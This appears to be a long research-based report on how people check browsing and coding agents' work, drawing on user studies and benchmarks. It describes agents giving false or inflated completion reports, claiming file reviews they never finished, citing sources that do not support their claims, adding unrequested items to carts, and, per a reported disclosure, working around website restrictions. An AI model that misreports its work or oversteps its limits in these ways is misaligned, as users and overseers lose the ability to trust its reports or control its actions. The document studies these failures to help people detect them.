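In the first study, each participant gave Magentic-UI three tasks at once. It had to add a Hawaiian pizza to a restaurant cart, list every tuna appetizer on a recipe site, and work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Participants could edit the plan, take over the browser or try again, so the results reflect the combined work of person and agent. Excluding attempts that timed out or hit technical errors, the result was wrong in 1 of 9 attempts at the pizza task, 5 of 10 at the recipe task and 10 of 12 at the aquarium task.

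The failed pizza order also included garlic puffs and fries. The log listed three items as added to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart in the browser held only two. Magentic-UI displays the browser next to the log, so the participant could have caught the error by looking at the cart.

When the agent produced a wrong recipe list, it had usually not scrolled down to the appetizer section, although the section's heading was visible. One participant noticed that the agent had found only five of the six recipes but considered this "probably good enough".

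The aquarium task needed a ticket price for a five-year-old. In six attempts, the agent could not find the price and estimated it. Only three of the six participants noticed, and none of them got the correct answer. The hotel agent made a similar mistake when it noted "Refundable, since the filter is on". Both agents assumed something they had not found, and the answers still looked normal.

The agent also assumed the family lived outside Washington State, although residents can get different prices. Two participants noticed this, one after Magentic-UI prompted them and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. The researchers did not count such default choices as errors unless the participant had specified something else, so 10 of 12 is a lenient count.

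Several participants looked at the final answer first and opened the trace only if the answer seemed wrong. This can catch an absurd total, but a plausible wrong total gives the user no reason to look further. One participant noticed that the agent was not on the aquarium's official website but trusted it anyway.

Eight of the 12 participants wanted to do something else while the agent worked and review the run later. Nine complained that the text, screenshots or plans were too long, repetitive or hard to connect to meaningful steps. One said it was hard to go back after missing a point. These complaints led the researchers to try shorter displays.

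### Three ways to summarize a run

In the second study, participants returned to finished tasks and judged whether the agent's answer was correct. Eight of the 12 had also taken part in the first study. The researchers made three kinds of summary by hand, each linked to highlighted screenshots. The full trace was always available beside the summaries.

For the hotel search, the flowchart display would show a box for each main action, such as searching, filtering and sorting. The citation display would be a short answer with underlined phrases that open the supporting screenshots. The specification display would list the user's requirements, such as "refundable" and "12 to 14 March", and mark whether the agent had met each one. Below the requirements, it would list the agent's assumptions, for example that 500 metres counts as near the station.

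| Display | Correct judgments when the agent was wrong | Correct judgments when the agent was right | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

The column for wrong answers is the most informative, because someone who accepts every answer would score 100% on the right answers and 0% on the wrong ones. Participants came fairly close to accepting every answer when they had the flowchart.

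The three percentages for wrong answers work out to 9, 12 and 15 correct judgments out of 23, so the gap between the best and worst displays is only six judgments. Each display also had its own tasks, so differences in difficulty may explain some of the gap. For some tasks, the researchers also accepted "insufficient information" as a correct response.

Participants took longest with the specification display, partly because it separated the requirements from the order of events. They went back to the full trace eight times with this display, four times with the flowchart, and twice with the citations. On average, they ranked the full trace last for overall preference but first for checking an answer.

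The specification display also had a weakness that the accuracy figures don't capture. The researchers marked a requirement as met whenever the agent's trace recorded it as met, even if it wasn't. In the hotel search, the agent treated the filter as on, so the display would probably have shown the user a check mark next to "refundable", a condition the agent had not met.

### Why a reasonable process is persuasive

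When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often said that the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote that the steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct". Six of the 12 gave this kind of explanation.

Users can catch some errors by checking the agent's process. One participant correctly rejected an answer because the task required checking whether a reviewer had a child, and the agent had never done so. Users can see a missing step like this in an outline of the run, but a failed step is much harder to spot because the outline looks the same as if the step had worked.

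This can be put in terms of probability. Let *L* mean that the booking site lost the filter, and let *V* stand for the lines the user saw, such as "Filtering for free cancellation" and "Sorting by price, lowest first". If the agent would produce the same lines in either case, then:

P(*V* | *L*) = P(*V* | not *L*), and therefore P(*L* | *V*) = P(*L*)

Reading the lines should not change the user's estimate of this risk, because the lines add no evidence about the filter. They show only that the agent remembered the condition, which users can easily mistake for proof that the condition was met.

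Participants also trusted answers because they came with evidence. One accepted a wrong answer because the display had supporting evidence "for all the criteria that I can think of". Several did not open every screenshot when a claim had more than one, and some missed something but believed they had checked thoroughly.

Citations can also narrow what a person checks. One participant complained that citations force users to follow the agent's path, making it hard to validate the answer with other sources. A user who opens the cited pages for Hotel Linden and Station Inn can confirm both prices without learning that Hotel Merian exists.

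### Faster checking with more misplaced confidence

For the third study, the researchers combined the list of requirements and assumptions with the full trace. Selecting a requirement highlighted the relevant text and screenshot. The display also distinguished requirements the agent had contradicted from those it had found no information about. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary trace, and half of the answers were wrong. They had about five minutes per task and could use the web freely.

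When participants correctly identified a wrong answer, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the ordinary one. Overall accuracy was nearly the same, at 77% (37 of 48 judgments) with the new display and 73% (35 of 48) with the ordinary one.

The published averages imply that the two additional correct judgments came from right answers that participants had rejected with the ordinary trace. Participants missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, so although the new display helped people find errors sooner, it did not help them find more.

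The new display also made participants more confident in the errors they missed. On a scale from 1 to 7, their average confidence in wrong answers they accepted rose from 3.6 with the ordinary trace to 4.8 with the new display. Their confidence in right answers they accepted fell slightly, from 5.0 to 4.7. Participants were less sure of wrong answers than right ones when they used the ordinary trace, and this doubt could have prompted a second look, but the difference nearly disappeared with the new display.

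Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green check marks contributed to this. Participants also tended to check the parts that were easy to verify, such as the arithmetic, and missed an error elsewhere. Recalculating the aquarium savings, for example, would not reveal that one of the ticket prices was a guess.

These figures come from only 12 people, so they are imprecise. The 95% interval for the change in speed includes zero, and the one for confidence in missed errors nearly does. All participants worked at one large technology company and had experience with agents, so they may be better at checking than most consumers. But the new display was unfamiliar to them, and several found it hard to learn.

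The runs also used older models, GPT-4o in the second study and GPT-5 in the third. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes, but the accuracy figures measure how often people recognize a wrong answer when they see one, and people don't necessarily get better at this when the agent improves. Rarer errors could even be harder to catch if users get out of the habit of checking.

People find errors more reliably when they know there is one. *ReUseIt* (Liu, Sra and colleagues, 2026) gave six people at a large company screen recordings of runs in which a browsing agent had failed. All six found problems, including filters that the agent had never applied, as in the hotel search. They each spent roughly five minutes on each of three runs, often pausing and replaying the recordings. Even then, they were not always sure of the cause. One participant couldn't tell whether a click had failed because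 of the agent or a fault in the website.

Five minutes is a long time to spend checking a hotel search that the user could repeat by hand. One of Liu's participants similarly said that correcting an agent could take as long as doing the task themselves.

### Watching during short waits

Watching an agent work might spare users a long review afterwards. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (Pu, Cai and colleagues, October 2026) is a study of what people do while they wait for an agent to finish. The researchers, from the University of Toronto and Google DeepMind, first interviewed 12 people at a large technology company who use agents every day for work such as coding, research and video. The interviewees' waits lasted from 15 seconds to several minutes, and they found it hard to predict how long each would be.

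Ten of the 12 participants often watched the agent to catch mistakes. One had stopped a run after noticing the agent looking in the wrong folder. But watching often felt like wasted time, and most participants found the traces hard to follow. One participant without a technical background couldn't evaluate what the agent was doing and said, "I basically trust it". Eleven reported switching to other work while they waited, and seven turned to their phones or social media.

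The researchers then built Sidecar, a panel next to the agent's chat in the same browser tab. A separate model reads the conversation, the agent's displayed reasoning and its work so far, then lists choices the agent made without being asked and ideas the user might want to explore. In one example from the paper, a user asks for a website to organize a potluck dinner, and Sidecar shows that the agent has chosen a formula for the number of dishes. The user can ask Sidecar about this while the agent keeps working. Sidecar cannot change the agent's work directly, and nothing goes to the agent unless the user sends it.

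Sixteen employees of a large technology company tested Sidecar. Half made short videos and half built small web applications, and each person did one task with the panel and one without it. The median wait was a little over a minute in both conditions. The table shows median ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Measure | Without Sidecar | With Sidecar |
|---|---|---|
| Share of waiting time spent away from the agent's tab | 35% | 13% |
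| Waits in which the participant left the tab | 26 of 56 | 7 of 63 |
| Attention drifted during the wait | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| Mental demand | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| Understood the agent's work during the wait | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Noticed unrequested choices by the agent | 5.0 | 6.0 |

The changes in drifting attention and mental demand were statistically significant, but not those in the last two rows, the measures that matter most for catching an agent's mistakes. Participants paid more attention and worked harder, but the ratings don't show that they understood the agent any better.

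The interviews after the test were more favorable. Six participants said Sidecar helped them discover unwanted decisions while the agent was still working. One noticed what kind of game the agent was building and stepped in. Without Sidecar, this participant had understood the agent's work only after seeing the finished interface. With only 16 people, a real benefit could easily fail to reach statistical significance. The researchers also relied on participants' own ratings and did not plant errors to see whether people would find them.

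Participants welcomed some of the extra mental effort because they were thinking about their own project, but they also spent effort working out how a suggestion related to the agent's work. One person felt caught in a loop of thinking ahead when new suggestions kept arriving. A designer received suggestions about an algorithm, but had wanted to leave the algorithm to the agent and would rather have known where the agent got the fonts and spacing. Many participants also paid more attention to Sidecar than to the code in the main chat.

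These were creative tasks in a single session, and five participants mentioned that the novelty of Sidecar affected their engagement. A hotel search has a right answer, so its user needs fewer new ideas and more warnings. A panel like Sidecar could help if it listed "treated the filter as proof that the room is refundable" among the agent's decisions. The model behind the panel would need access to the agent's note from step 5, which a consumer product might withhold from outside tools.

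### Visible effort and perceived quality

Watching an agent work can also make its result seem better than it is. Buell and Norton (2011) studied this effect in *The Labor Illusion*, using simulated travel websites, long before browsing agents existed. In their first experiment, 266 people searched for the same trip. Some received the results immediately. The others waited 10 to 60 seconds and saw a progress bar, either alone or with a changing list of the sites being searched and the fares found so far.

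Everyone received identical flights and prices. People who had waited with the list gave the service an average of 5.36 out of 7 for perceived value, compared with 4.96 for those who had seen only the bar. The score combined ratings of the service's quality, whether people would use it, what they would pay and whether others would approve of it. Ratings generally fell as the wait grew longer, but the version with the list scored higher at every wait time.

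In the second experiment, 118 people tried two competing sites, one instant and one slow, which again returned the same results. When the slow site showed its work, 62% preferred it after a 30-second wait and 63% after a 60-second wait. When it showed only a progress bar, 42% and 23% preferred it.

Buell and Norton call this the labor illusion. They argue that people who see a company working for them feel they should give something back, and so value the service more. A browsing agent's work is real, unlike the simulated searches in these experiments, but the user may give it credit for effort that did not improve the answer. The hotel agent's line "Comparing with Station Inn" makes the search look more thorough, although neither room was refundable.

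These experiments measured how much people valued a service and contained no wrong answers for them to find. They give users a reason to distrust the feeling that an agent has been thorough, but they don't show how many errors people miss because of that feeling.

Visible reasoning can have a similar effect in chatbots. *Watching AI Think* (2026) describes an experiment in which people discussed their habits and feelings with a chatbot. Before each reply, some saw "thinking" text written to seem either emotionally supportive or expert. The presence and style of this text changed how much people trusted the chatbot and how empathetic it seemed.

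*Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026) tested whether visible reasoning also helps people reach the right answer. 559 people solved ten logic problems, like those in US law school admission tests, with help from GPT-5. One group saw only the model's answers, and another also saw a summary of its reasoning. The two groups performed about equally well, although the researchers had expected the summaries to improve people's scores. The group with summaries trusted the model more and found it more appealing to use. Both groups substantially overestimated how well they had done.

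This comparison had far more participants than the Microsoft studies, so chance is less likely to explain its results. But logic problems contain everything needed to solve them, while a hotel search depends on pages the user may not have seen. If a summary doesn't help people check a self-contained problem, it seems unlikely to help much with a web search.

### Doubts among experienced users

People who use agents at work often know that an agent's account of its actions may be wrong. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about agents such as Claude Code and Codex. In the survey, 62.6% expressed doubt about actions that agents claimed to be taking. One interviewee said that trusting a tool "doesn't mean it does what it claims to".

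The figure describes people's doubts and does not measure how often the agents' claims were false. The respondents were volunteers, many of whom the researchers reached through professional contacts and social media, so people with strong opinions may be overrepresented.

In the same survey, 73.0% of respondents believed they fully understood what their agents did, but almost half of the interviewees described their understanding as partial or absent. Several could follow an agent's output but did not know how it decided what to do or when to ask for permission.

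In the survey, 73.9% of respondents reviewed an agent's changes manually, and 67.0% checked its reasoning trace, logs or sequence of actions. A programmer can check an agent's work by comparing the old and new versions of a file and running the program, but someone who asked for a hotel would have to open the booking page and read the terms.

Even these users don't always check. Time pressure, fatigue or too much information led 42.1% to read less of the reasoning or skip it, and 31.8% watched an agent less closely once it had proved reliable. One interviewee, who had three hours to deliver some work, said they tested what the agent produced without reading any of it first.

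Permission requests have the same problem. Of the respondents, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, while 20.6% approved them by default. Salerno and colleagues also cite an experiment in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work and explicitly approved most of the actions in which the agent went too far. A confirmation request lets the user stop a hotel booking, but a user who has already approved dozens of harmless requests may not read it.

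### How much detail to show

The best argument for showing more detail is that some errors are visible only in the details. In the examples so far, these were an empty filter box, an estimated ticket price and a cart with one item missing. If a summary omits such details, the user has no other way to find the mistake. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 57.9% of practitioners wanted persistent information or audit logs, and 45.8% wanted to see more clearly what an agent had accessed.

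People find long traces tiring and hard to use. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), people rated the raw reasoning of DeepSeek's R1 model as the hardest to understand and the most mentally demanding of several kinds of explanation. They found summaries easier to follow and also thought them more faithful, though this was only their impression.

Fernandes and colleagues also showed a third group the full raw reasoning. This group scored lower than the group that saw only answers, and it overestimated its own performance the most. The reasoning came from a different model, gpt-oss-20b, because GPT-5's reasoning is hidden. The researchers chose problems on which both models performed equally well, but this group also had to press a button to see the final answer. The lower scores may therefore have causes besides the amount of text.

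Full detail is most useful to someone who already suspects a particular error. Liu's participants knew the runs had failed and could replay the recordings until they found out where. Most users don't suspect an error, and a longer trace doesn't make them suspect one. But users couldn't confirm an error without the detail, so it is better to keep the full trace and put the most doubtful points at the top. Salerno and colleagues likewise recommend making the important parts easier to find instead of just showing more.

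The Microsoft studies suggest putting the agent's assumptions and what it couldn't find first. Half of the participants in the second study praised the list of assumptions, and two used it to find errors. One liked the specification display because it showed what the agent had been unable to find, while the other two displays made the agent seem confident with little reason. For the hotel search, the most useful line would be "Cancellation terms not seen; assumed from the filter", because the user would then know to check the terms before booking.

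An agent can produce that line only if it recognizes its own assumption. If the line comes from the agent's notes, which record that the filter is on, the display may repeat the mistake. A separate check of the page would be more reliable. ReUseIt, a system built by Liu and colleagues, takes a screenshot before or after an important action and asks a model whether the page meets a stated condition. For the hotel search, the condition could be that the "Free cancellation" box is still ticked after sorting. If the check fails, the agent retries up to three times, then tells the user where it got stuck and why.

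On 15 web tasks and variations of them, agents succeeded in 70.1% of runs with ReUseIt and 24.2% without it. Giving agents only a high-level plan from an earlier successful run raised the rate to 48.6%, so the checks and recovery steps probably account for only part of the gain. GPT-4o judged which runs succeeded, and it agreed with a human reviewer in 78% of 45 audited cases. ReUseIt has to run each task and its variations several times to learn which conditions to check. That may be worthwhile for a search someone repeats every week, but a traveler who needs one room for two nights in March would have to write the condition into the request or look at the box.

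## How often agents report success when the task was not done

A traveler who doesn't look at the filter box can rely only on the agent's final report. In the hotel example, the agent recommended a room at Hotel Linden in its report as the cheapest refundable one, but it wasn't refundable. This is a false completion report, a final message in which an agent claims to have done a task that it hasn't done, or hasn't done as the user asked.

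### Errors behind a false report

Sometimes the agent reports an action that never took place. Yin and colleagues describe a case on a stock-trading website they built. The task was to sell every share of the worst-performing holding and spend the proceeds on the best performer. The site first returned errors, then marked the orders "pending" and never carried them out. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported that it had "Successfully sold all 92 shares of VTI", although it had sold none and the pending status was visible at the time.

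In other cases the agent does something other than what the user asked for. *VeriCUA* (2026), which presents a system for checking agents' work, includes a run in which the user wanted one video and the agent recorded three clips. Two other automatic checkers accepted the result. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for the cheapest certified pre-owned Porsche 911 that met several conditions. The agent set the right filters and sorted by price, but picked a car that wasn't the cheapest in the results.

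An agent may also present a guess as a finding. In another of Rosset's cases, an agent listed the services available at several UPS pickup points. The locations were right and the services sounded normal for UPS. The list may have been correct, but none of the agent's screenshots showed those services.

A source can be real and relevant without supporting the claim. One agent researched an image-captioning model and reported that the model improved a standard caption score by 6.2%. The agent had opened the paper's summary, which gave the figure as 2.8%. A user who saw a link to that paper would probably have trusted the agent's number.

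An agent may also do something extra that the user learns about only later. One agent, asked to compare delivery times for a coolant sensor at Amazon and AutoZone, put the sensor in a shopping cart. Someone who read only the comparison would have no reason to check the cart. In Yin's tests, 18% of the failures that the researchers classified for the six main agents were similar. The agent had made every change the task required but had usually also altered something it should have left alone.

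### Browsing agents that declared unfinished tasks finished

Yin's study, published in September 2026, also measured how often browsing agents end a run as finished when the task has failed. The researchers used 519 tasks on seven websites, including stand-ins for Amazon, Gmail and Booking. They ignored the agents' messages and scored the data on the web server. For example, an agent asked to mark five invoice emails as read failed if it marked only four or if it also marked an unrelated email.

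| Model | Tasks passed on unmodified sites | Tasks passed on altered sites | Share of "finished" runs on altered sites that had failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.1% | 44.5% | 54% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 63.2% | 42.6% | 57% |
| GPT-5.4 | 61.3% | 35.1% | 65% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.5% | 31.6% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.3% | 28.1% | 58% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 33.1% | 15.2% | 85% |

On altered sites, four of the six agents each reported finishing 99 to 100% of their runs, so users could learn almost nothing from these reports about whether a task was done. The other two, both Claude models, reported finishing only about 65% of their runs, but more than half of the runs they reported as finished had failed.

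The last column probably overstates how often agents made a false claim. An agent declares a run finished by calling a particular function, but it may still admit a problem in the accompanying message. The researchers also searched the agents' final reasoning for words such as "saved", "success" and "done". In 62% of the classified failures, the agent declared the run finished although a required change was missing, and used one of these words in its reasoning. This measure is rough, since "done" also appears in "not done".

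The altered sites also had more faults than users normally encounter. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 72.1% of the tasks on the unmodified sites, so if it had declared every run there finished, about 28% of those reports would have been wrong. That rate may be closer to what users can expect from this model on similar tasks, though newer models probably do better.

Agents did especially badly when a site confirmed a change that its server hadn't made. They failed 70% of these runs, ranging from 62% to 94% depending on the model. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a product return, received a false confirmation and declared the task finished at step 5 without checking the order's status. The agents' instructions had told them to verify the task before reporting. The agents passed 20% to 41% of the altered tasks that mainly required checking a result. People passed 85% on their first attempt, but they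 tried only a small sample of these tasks.

*StressWeb* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 149 tasks across 10 websites built for the study. The agents claimed more successes than they achieved, even when the sites worked normally. When some buttons needed a double click, the agents claimed up to 5.3 successes for every real one. In that worst case, at least 81% of the claims were false. The models included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which are now old, and few real websites have buttons like these.

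Another test made the news at about the same time. According to Lagonsin (2026), in *AI agents fail to ace browsing tasks in Decodo test*, the company Decodo scored how clearly vendors documented 10 functions for 45 agents, then tried out selected claims. The agents averaged 0.43 out of 2 points for transactions, often because they reached the checkout but couldn't complete the purchase. The test didn't measure how often agents wrongly told users they had succeeded. The headline of TechRadar's *Research finds AI agents haven't quite mastered real-world browsing tasks* continues "despite claiming they can", but those claims came from the companies that sell the agents.

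False reports can also inflate published success rates if the software that scores the runs accepts them. In 2025, when one reported success rate had reached 89%, Xue, Qi and colleagues warned that agents were probably less competent than their benchmark scores suggested. Rosset and colleagues found a similar problem in April 2026. On the tasks from Xue's study, GPT-5 succeeded 62.0% of the time according to the benchmark's own checker, but 48.6% according to a stricter checker that compares the agent's claims with its screenshots. The true rate may lie between the two, because the stricter checker also rejected nearly a third of the runs that people had judged successful.

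### Work that agents left out

An agent can also do part of a task and report as if it had done all of it. The best evidence comes from coding agents, which read and edit files instead of web pages. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues asked 12 models to review sets of files, for example to find security problems in a billing service. Each model could have held all the files in memory during a single run. The researchers counted a file as read if the model had received even one line that appeared only in that file.

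In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unread. These 774 incomplete runs ended as follows:

| What the agent reported | Share of incomplete runs |
|---|---|
| Claimed to have reviewed everything | 52.8% |
| Did not mention the gap | 27.5% |
| Admitted that the review was incomplete | 19.6% |

The task asked agents to explain how they chose what to review, so they had an obvious place to mention the gap. Claude Opus 5 misled the user in 59% of its incomplete runs, Claude Fable 5 in 75% and GPT-5.6-luna in 96%. These models are newer than the ones in the browsing tests, which suggests that the problem has persisted as models have improved. But reviewing dozens of files differs from booking a room, so the percentages may not apply to web browsing.

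The researchers had planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a full review missed them about 1.8 times as often as agents that had read every file. A browsing agent could similarly open two of the 23 refundable hotels and report that it had compared them all.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) found that 69.3% of the unfaithful claims it classified overstated what the work had achieved. In 56 claims, the agent had completed one step or a limited test and treated it as proof of a broader result. For example, one agent wrote that a program "should start normally" after a test that hadn't used the program's actual services.

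Training may be part of the cause. Smyth and colleagues cite research suggesting that reinforcement learning makes models more sensitive to what they predict a grader will reward, which sometimes makes them less honest. If a grader can't easily tell finished work from work that only looks finished, a model can get the same reward for either. AI companies now look for this behavior. Anthropic scores its models on "false completion claims", and OpenAI lists "overclaiming success" among the misbehavior it has seen in GPT-5.6's coding work.

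Agents sometimes disclose that they couldn't do part of a task. In the Consumer Reports test of early AI browsers, Comet reported that it couldn't open the laptop makers' product pages and had relied on "recent and verified sources" instead. The reporter then doubted the data and had to spend time checking it, but without the warning, the comparison table would have looked as reliable as one based on the official pages.

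### Citations that do not support the claim

Many agents add links to their reports, but a linked page may not exist, may not support the claim, or may support only part of it. Recent audits suggest that missing pages are now a smaller problem than pages that don't fully support the claim, at least for some systems.

*OpenBioRQ* (2026) checked the citations in three open-weight models' answers to biomedical research questions. Nearly all of the cited papers existed. Of 4,649 citations to real papers, 37.4% fully supported the claim, 46.7% partly supported it, and 15.9% were to the wrong paper. DeepSeek-V4's citations fully supported the claim 41.2% of the time, compared with 29.8% for Qwen3.6. A second AI judge, however, put the share of wrong papers at 10.6%.

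Commercial research agents have done better in some tests. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) summarizes a 2025 benchmark of difficult research tasks in which the cited page supported the claim 78% of the time for OpenAI's deep research and 94% for Claude with web search. On DRACO, a 2026 test of 100 tasks based on real use of Perplexity, the best system scored 65% for citation quality and 68% for factual accuracy. The tests used different tasks and scoring rules, so the lower figures don't mean citations got worse in 2026.

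These audits covered research questions and written reports, so their percentages may not apply to shopping or booking.

The most common result in *OpenBioRQ* was partial support, where a source supports only part of what is claimed. This is easy to miss. For example, a link to Hotel Linden's page would have supported everything in the hotel agent's recommendation except the word "refundable". A log of the agent's actions might not reveal this. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) argues that such logs may not show which source supports which claim.

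### How to read a success message

How much a success message is worth depends on two rates. Let *p* be the share of runs that succeed, and *f* the share of failed runs that the agent reports as successes. If the agent always reports its real successes, the chance that a reported success is real is:

P(real | reported) = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Suppose an agent succeeds in 70 of 100 runs and reports 80% of its failures as successes. The user receives 70 true success messages and 24 false ones (80% of the 30 failures), so the chance that any one success message is true is 70/94, about 74%. The user could already have expected a 70% chance of success before reading the message, so the message adds only about four percentage points.

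The same formula can be written with odds, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

odds after the message = odds before the message × 1/*f*

If an agent reports 80% of its failures as successes, a success message multiplies the odds that the task was done by 1.25. The message would leave the odds unchanged if the agent reported every failure as a success, and would multiply them by 20 if it reported only 5% of failures that way.

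*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) measured both rates in simulated conversations with customer-service agents, which worked with company databases instead of web pages. In one example, an agent told an airline customer that it had updated a reservation and refunded $686, but the database contained no record of this. The table applies the formula to Advani's results and to one of Yin's browsing agents.

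| Setting | Runs that succeeded (*p*) | Failures reported as successes (*f*) | Chance that a reported success is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 70% | 80% | 74% |
| Airline service | 78% | 45% | 89% |
| Retail service | 78% | 47% | 88% |
| Telecom service | 89% | 3% | over 99% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro on altered websites | 45% | nearly 100% | about 45% |

In the last row, every statement that a run was finished counts as a success message, which is harsher than Advani's method. Advani counted a failure as a false success only if the agent's closing message claimed a completed action and didn't also admit a problem. In another 17% of the airline failures, the closing message was ambiguous. If customers had taken all of those messages as successes too, the chance in the airline row would fall from 89% to 85%.

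In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer could check whether a change had worked, which may explain why false success was so rare there. Advani is cautious about this explanation because only one of the three settings allowed such checks. Across models, the share of failures reported as successes ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. The Qwen model generated long reasoning about why an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had. Other AI models were poor at detecting the false messages, partly because confident closing language skewed their judgments.

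Users can't look up *p* and *f* for a particular request. Both depend on the product, the website and the difficulty of the task, and no company publishes them for its consumer agent. But the formula shows that an agent's success messages become more reliable when it completes more tasks, even if it misreports the same share of its failures. If *f* stays at 80%, raising *p* from 70% to 95% raises the chance that a success message is true from 74% to 96%. The share of all runs that end in a false success message falls from 24% to 4%, though users still can't tell from the message which runs those are.

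The same wording can also mean different things from different models. In the file reviews by Smyth and colleagues, Grok-4.6 falsely claimed a full review in only 8 of its 82 incomplete runs, but in another 54 it didn't mention that the review was incomplete. Claude Opus 5 falsely claimed a full review in 36 of its 61 incomplete runs and disclosed the gap in the other 25. The absence of a warning from Grok was therefore weak evidence that it had finished the review.

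### Failures that reviewers missed at first

All of these rates come from tests in which researchers compared the agent's message with what had happened. Outside a test, that comparison happens only if someone decides to make it. On 9 October 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping.

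In one run, the user asked for a list of neighborhood maps of Brooklyn. The agent found the right page and extracted the names of the maps, but left the list out of its final answer. The annotator wrote that the run "felt close to correct" at first. The annotator had also given the agent too much credit in the Porsche and UPS cases, and concluded that agents often failed in the "last mile", after a mostly correct process.

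These annotators had the screenshots of each run, and their job was to examine them. An ordinary user has less of the record and less reason to look at it. If an agent submitted an unwanted form during a hotel search and then reported a sensible room, the user might learn about the form only when someone replied to it.

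## Which parts of a result a user can verify

The hotel agent's one-sentence report contains five claims: the room is at Hotel Linden, the hotel is near the station, two nights cost €148, the booking is refundable, and no other refundable room is cheaper. A user can check the location on a map in a few seconds but needs to run a new search to check the last claim.

How a user can check a claim depends on whether the evidence is on a page that anyone can open, on a page that changes with the visitor's settings, in another company's records, or only in the record of the run. The table covers the agent's own claims and three other common ones: that it booked a room, how many hotels it compared, and why it chose one.

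| Claim | Type of claim | How to check it | Answer in the hotel example |
|---|---|---|---|
| "350 metres from the station" | Fact on a public page | Open the hotel's page or a map | True |
| "€148 for two nights", "refundable" | Fact that depends on page state | Enter the same dates, guests and login, then open the room | Price true, "refundable" false |
| "I booked the room" | Action with an outside trace | Booking account, confirmation email, bank record | The agent booked nothing |
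| "The cheapest refundable room" | Completeness | Repeat the search | False: the right answer is Hotel Merian at €184 |
| "I compared all 23 refundable hotels" | Process | Full record of the run | False: it opened two hotels, neither with a refundable room |
| "I chose it for the price" | Reason for a choice | No direct check | Unknown |

### Checking each type of claim

A public page looks much the same to everyone, so the user can check a claim by opening the page and looking for that exact claim. Hotel Linden's address page can confirm the hotel's location, but not its refund terms.

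If an agent reports a refundable hotel room at €148 for 12 to 14 March, the user can check the price by searching for the same dates and number of guests, signed in only if the agent was. A different price doesn't prove that the agent was wrong, because the hotel may have changed it since the agent's search. To check that the room is refundable, the user has to open the €148 rate and read its terms, because booking sites often sell one room at two rates, and sometimes only the more expensive one is refundable.

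Users can make such checks easier by requesting the details in advance. A sample task in *OpenGCUA* (2026), a project to build open computer-use agents, requires a table of prices by hotel, date and booking site so that the user can verify the totals. It also requires each room's refund deadline, and the agent must not assume a cancellation policy. The hotel agent would have had trouble filling in that deadline, because neither hotel page it opened had cancellation terms in view. If it had made up a date, the user could have checked it against the page.

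If an agent reports that it has made a booking, the best evidence comes from the records of the other companies in the transaction, because those records don't depend on the agent's account. Each record covers only part of the booking, though. A bank record shows the amount and the recipient but not the dates or the cancellation terms, which are more likely to be in the confirmation email. The user should read that email directly, because the agent's summary of it isn't independent evidence.

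*AGIBenchmark* (2026) includes a task in which an agent books a hotel and train tickets after a timetable change. It scores the final bookings, the booking process and the agent's report separately. The report passes only if its itinerary matches the bookings and its stated spending is correct to within 0.01. A traveler could check both against the confirmations. The process score also requires that the agent never hold two hotel stays at once. An agent could break this rule, cancel the extra stay and still end up with the right bookings. The traveler might not notice unless the hotel charged a fee.

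A claim of completeness is easier to disprove than to prove. Finding one cheaper refundable room would disprove the claim that Hotel Linden is the cheapest, but the user can't confirm the claim from any single hotel's page and has to repeat the search. This can take less than a minute on a site with working filters. In the example, the user would sort by price, tick "Free cancellation", make sure the box stays ticked, and look at the first hotel in the list, which would be Hotel Merian. The check covers only that booking site, and another site may have a cheaper room.

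A confirmed purchase may still be a poor choice. In one *MemoryArena* (2026) example, GPT-5-mini searched for a gel moisturizer, opened the first result and bought it for $19.99. The fifth result was a better match and cost $13.45. The buyer's order history would accurately list the purchased product and its price, but not the cheaper, better match.

Agents also make mistakes when looking for the cheapest offer. *MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML* (2025) tested browsing agents on finding the cheapest offers in four online shops. The agents returned exactly the right set of offers in 50% to 75% of tasks, depending on the model. The models date from 2025 and newer ones probably do better, but an agent's claim that an offer is the cheapest is still worth checking when the price matters.

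Users need the full record to verify claims about process, such as "I compared twenty sites". Browser history can help if the agent worked in the user's own browser, but a visit to a page doesn't prove that the agent compared anything on it. Users can often skip this check. For example, someone who has repeated the search and found Hotel Merian doesn't need to know how many hotels the agent opened.

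The agent's reason for a choice is the hardest part of a result to check. *PriceBench* (2026) tests booking agents on 179 real New York hotels and randomly changes details such as the price and the room type, but even this test can reveal a model's preferences only across many choices. The user can still check whether the chosen hotel meets their conditions, which matters more for the booking.

### Restoring the pages behind an answer

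A link to search results often opens them without the filters, sort order or location the agent used. The user then has to find these settings in the log and enter them again. *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) describes a system that restores the settings automatically.

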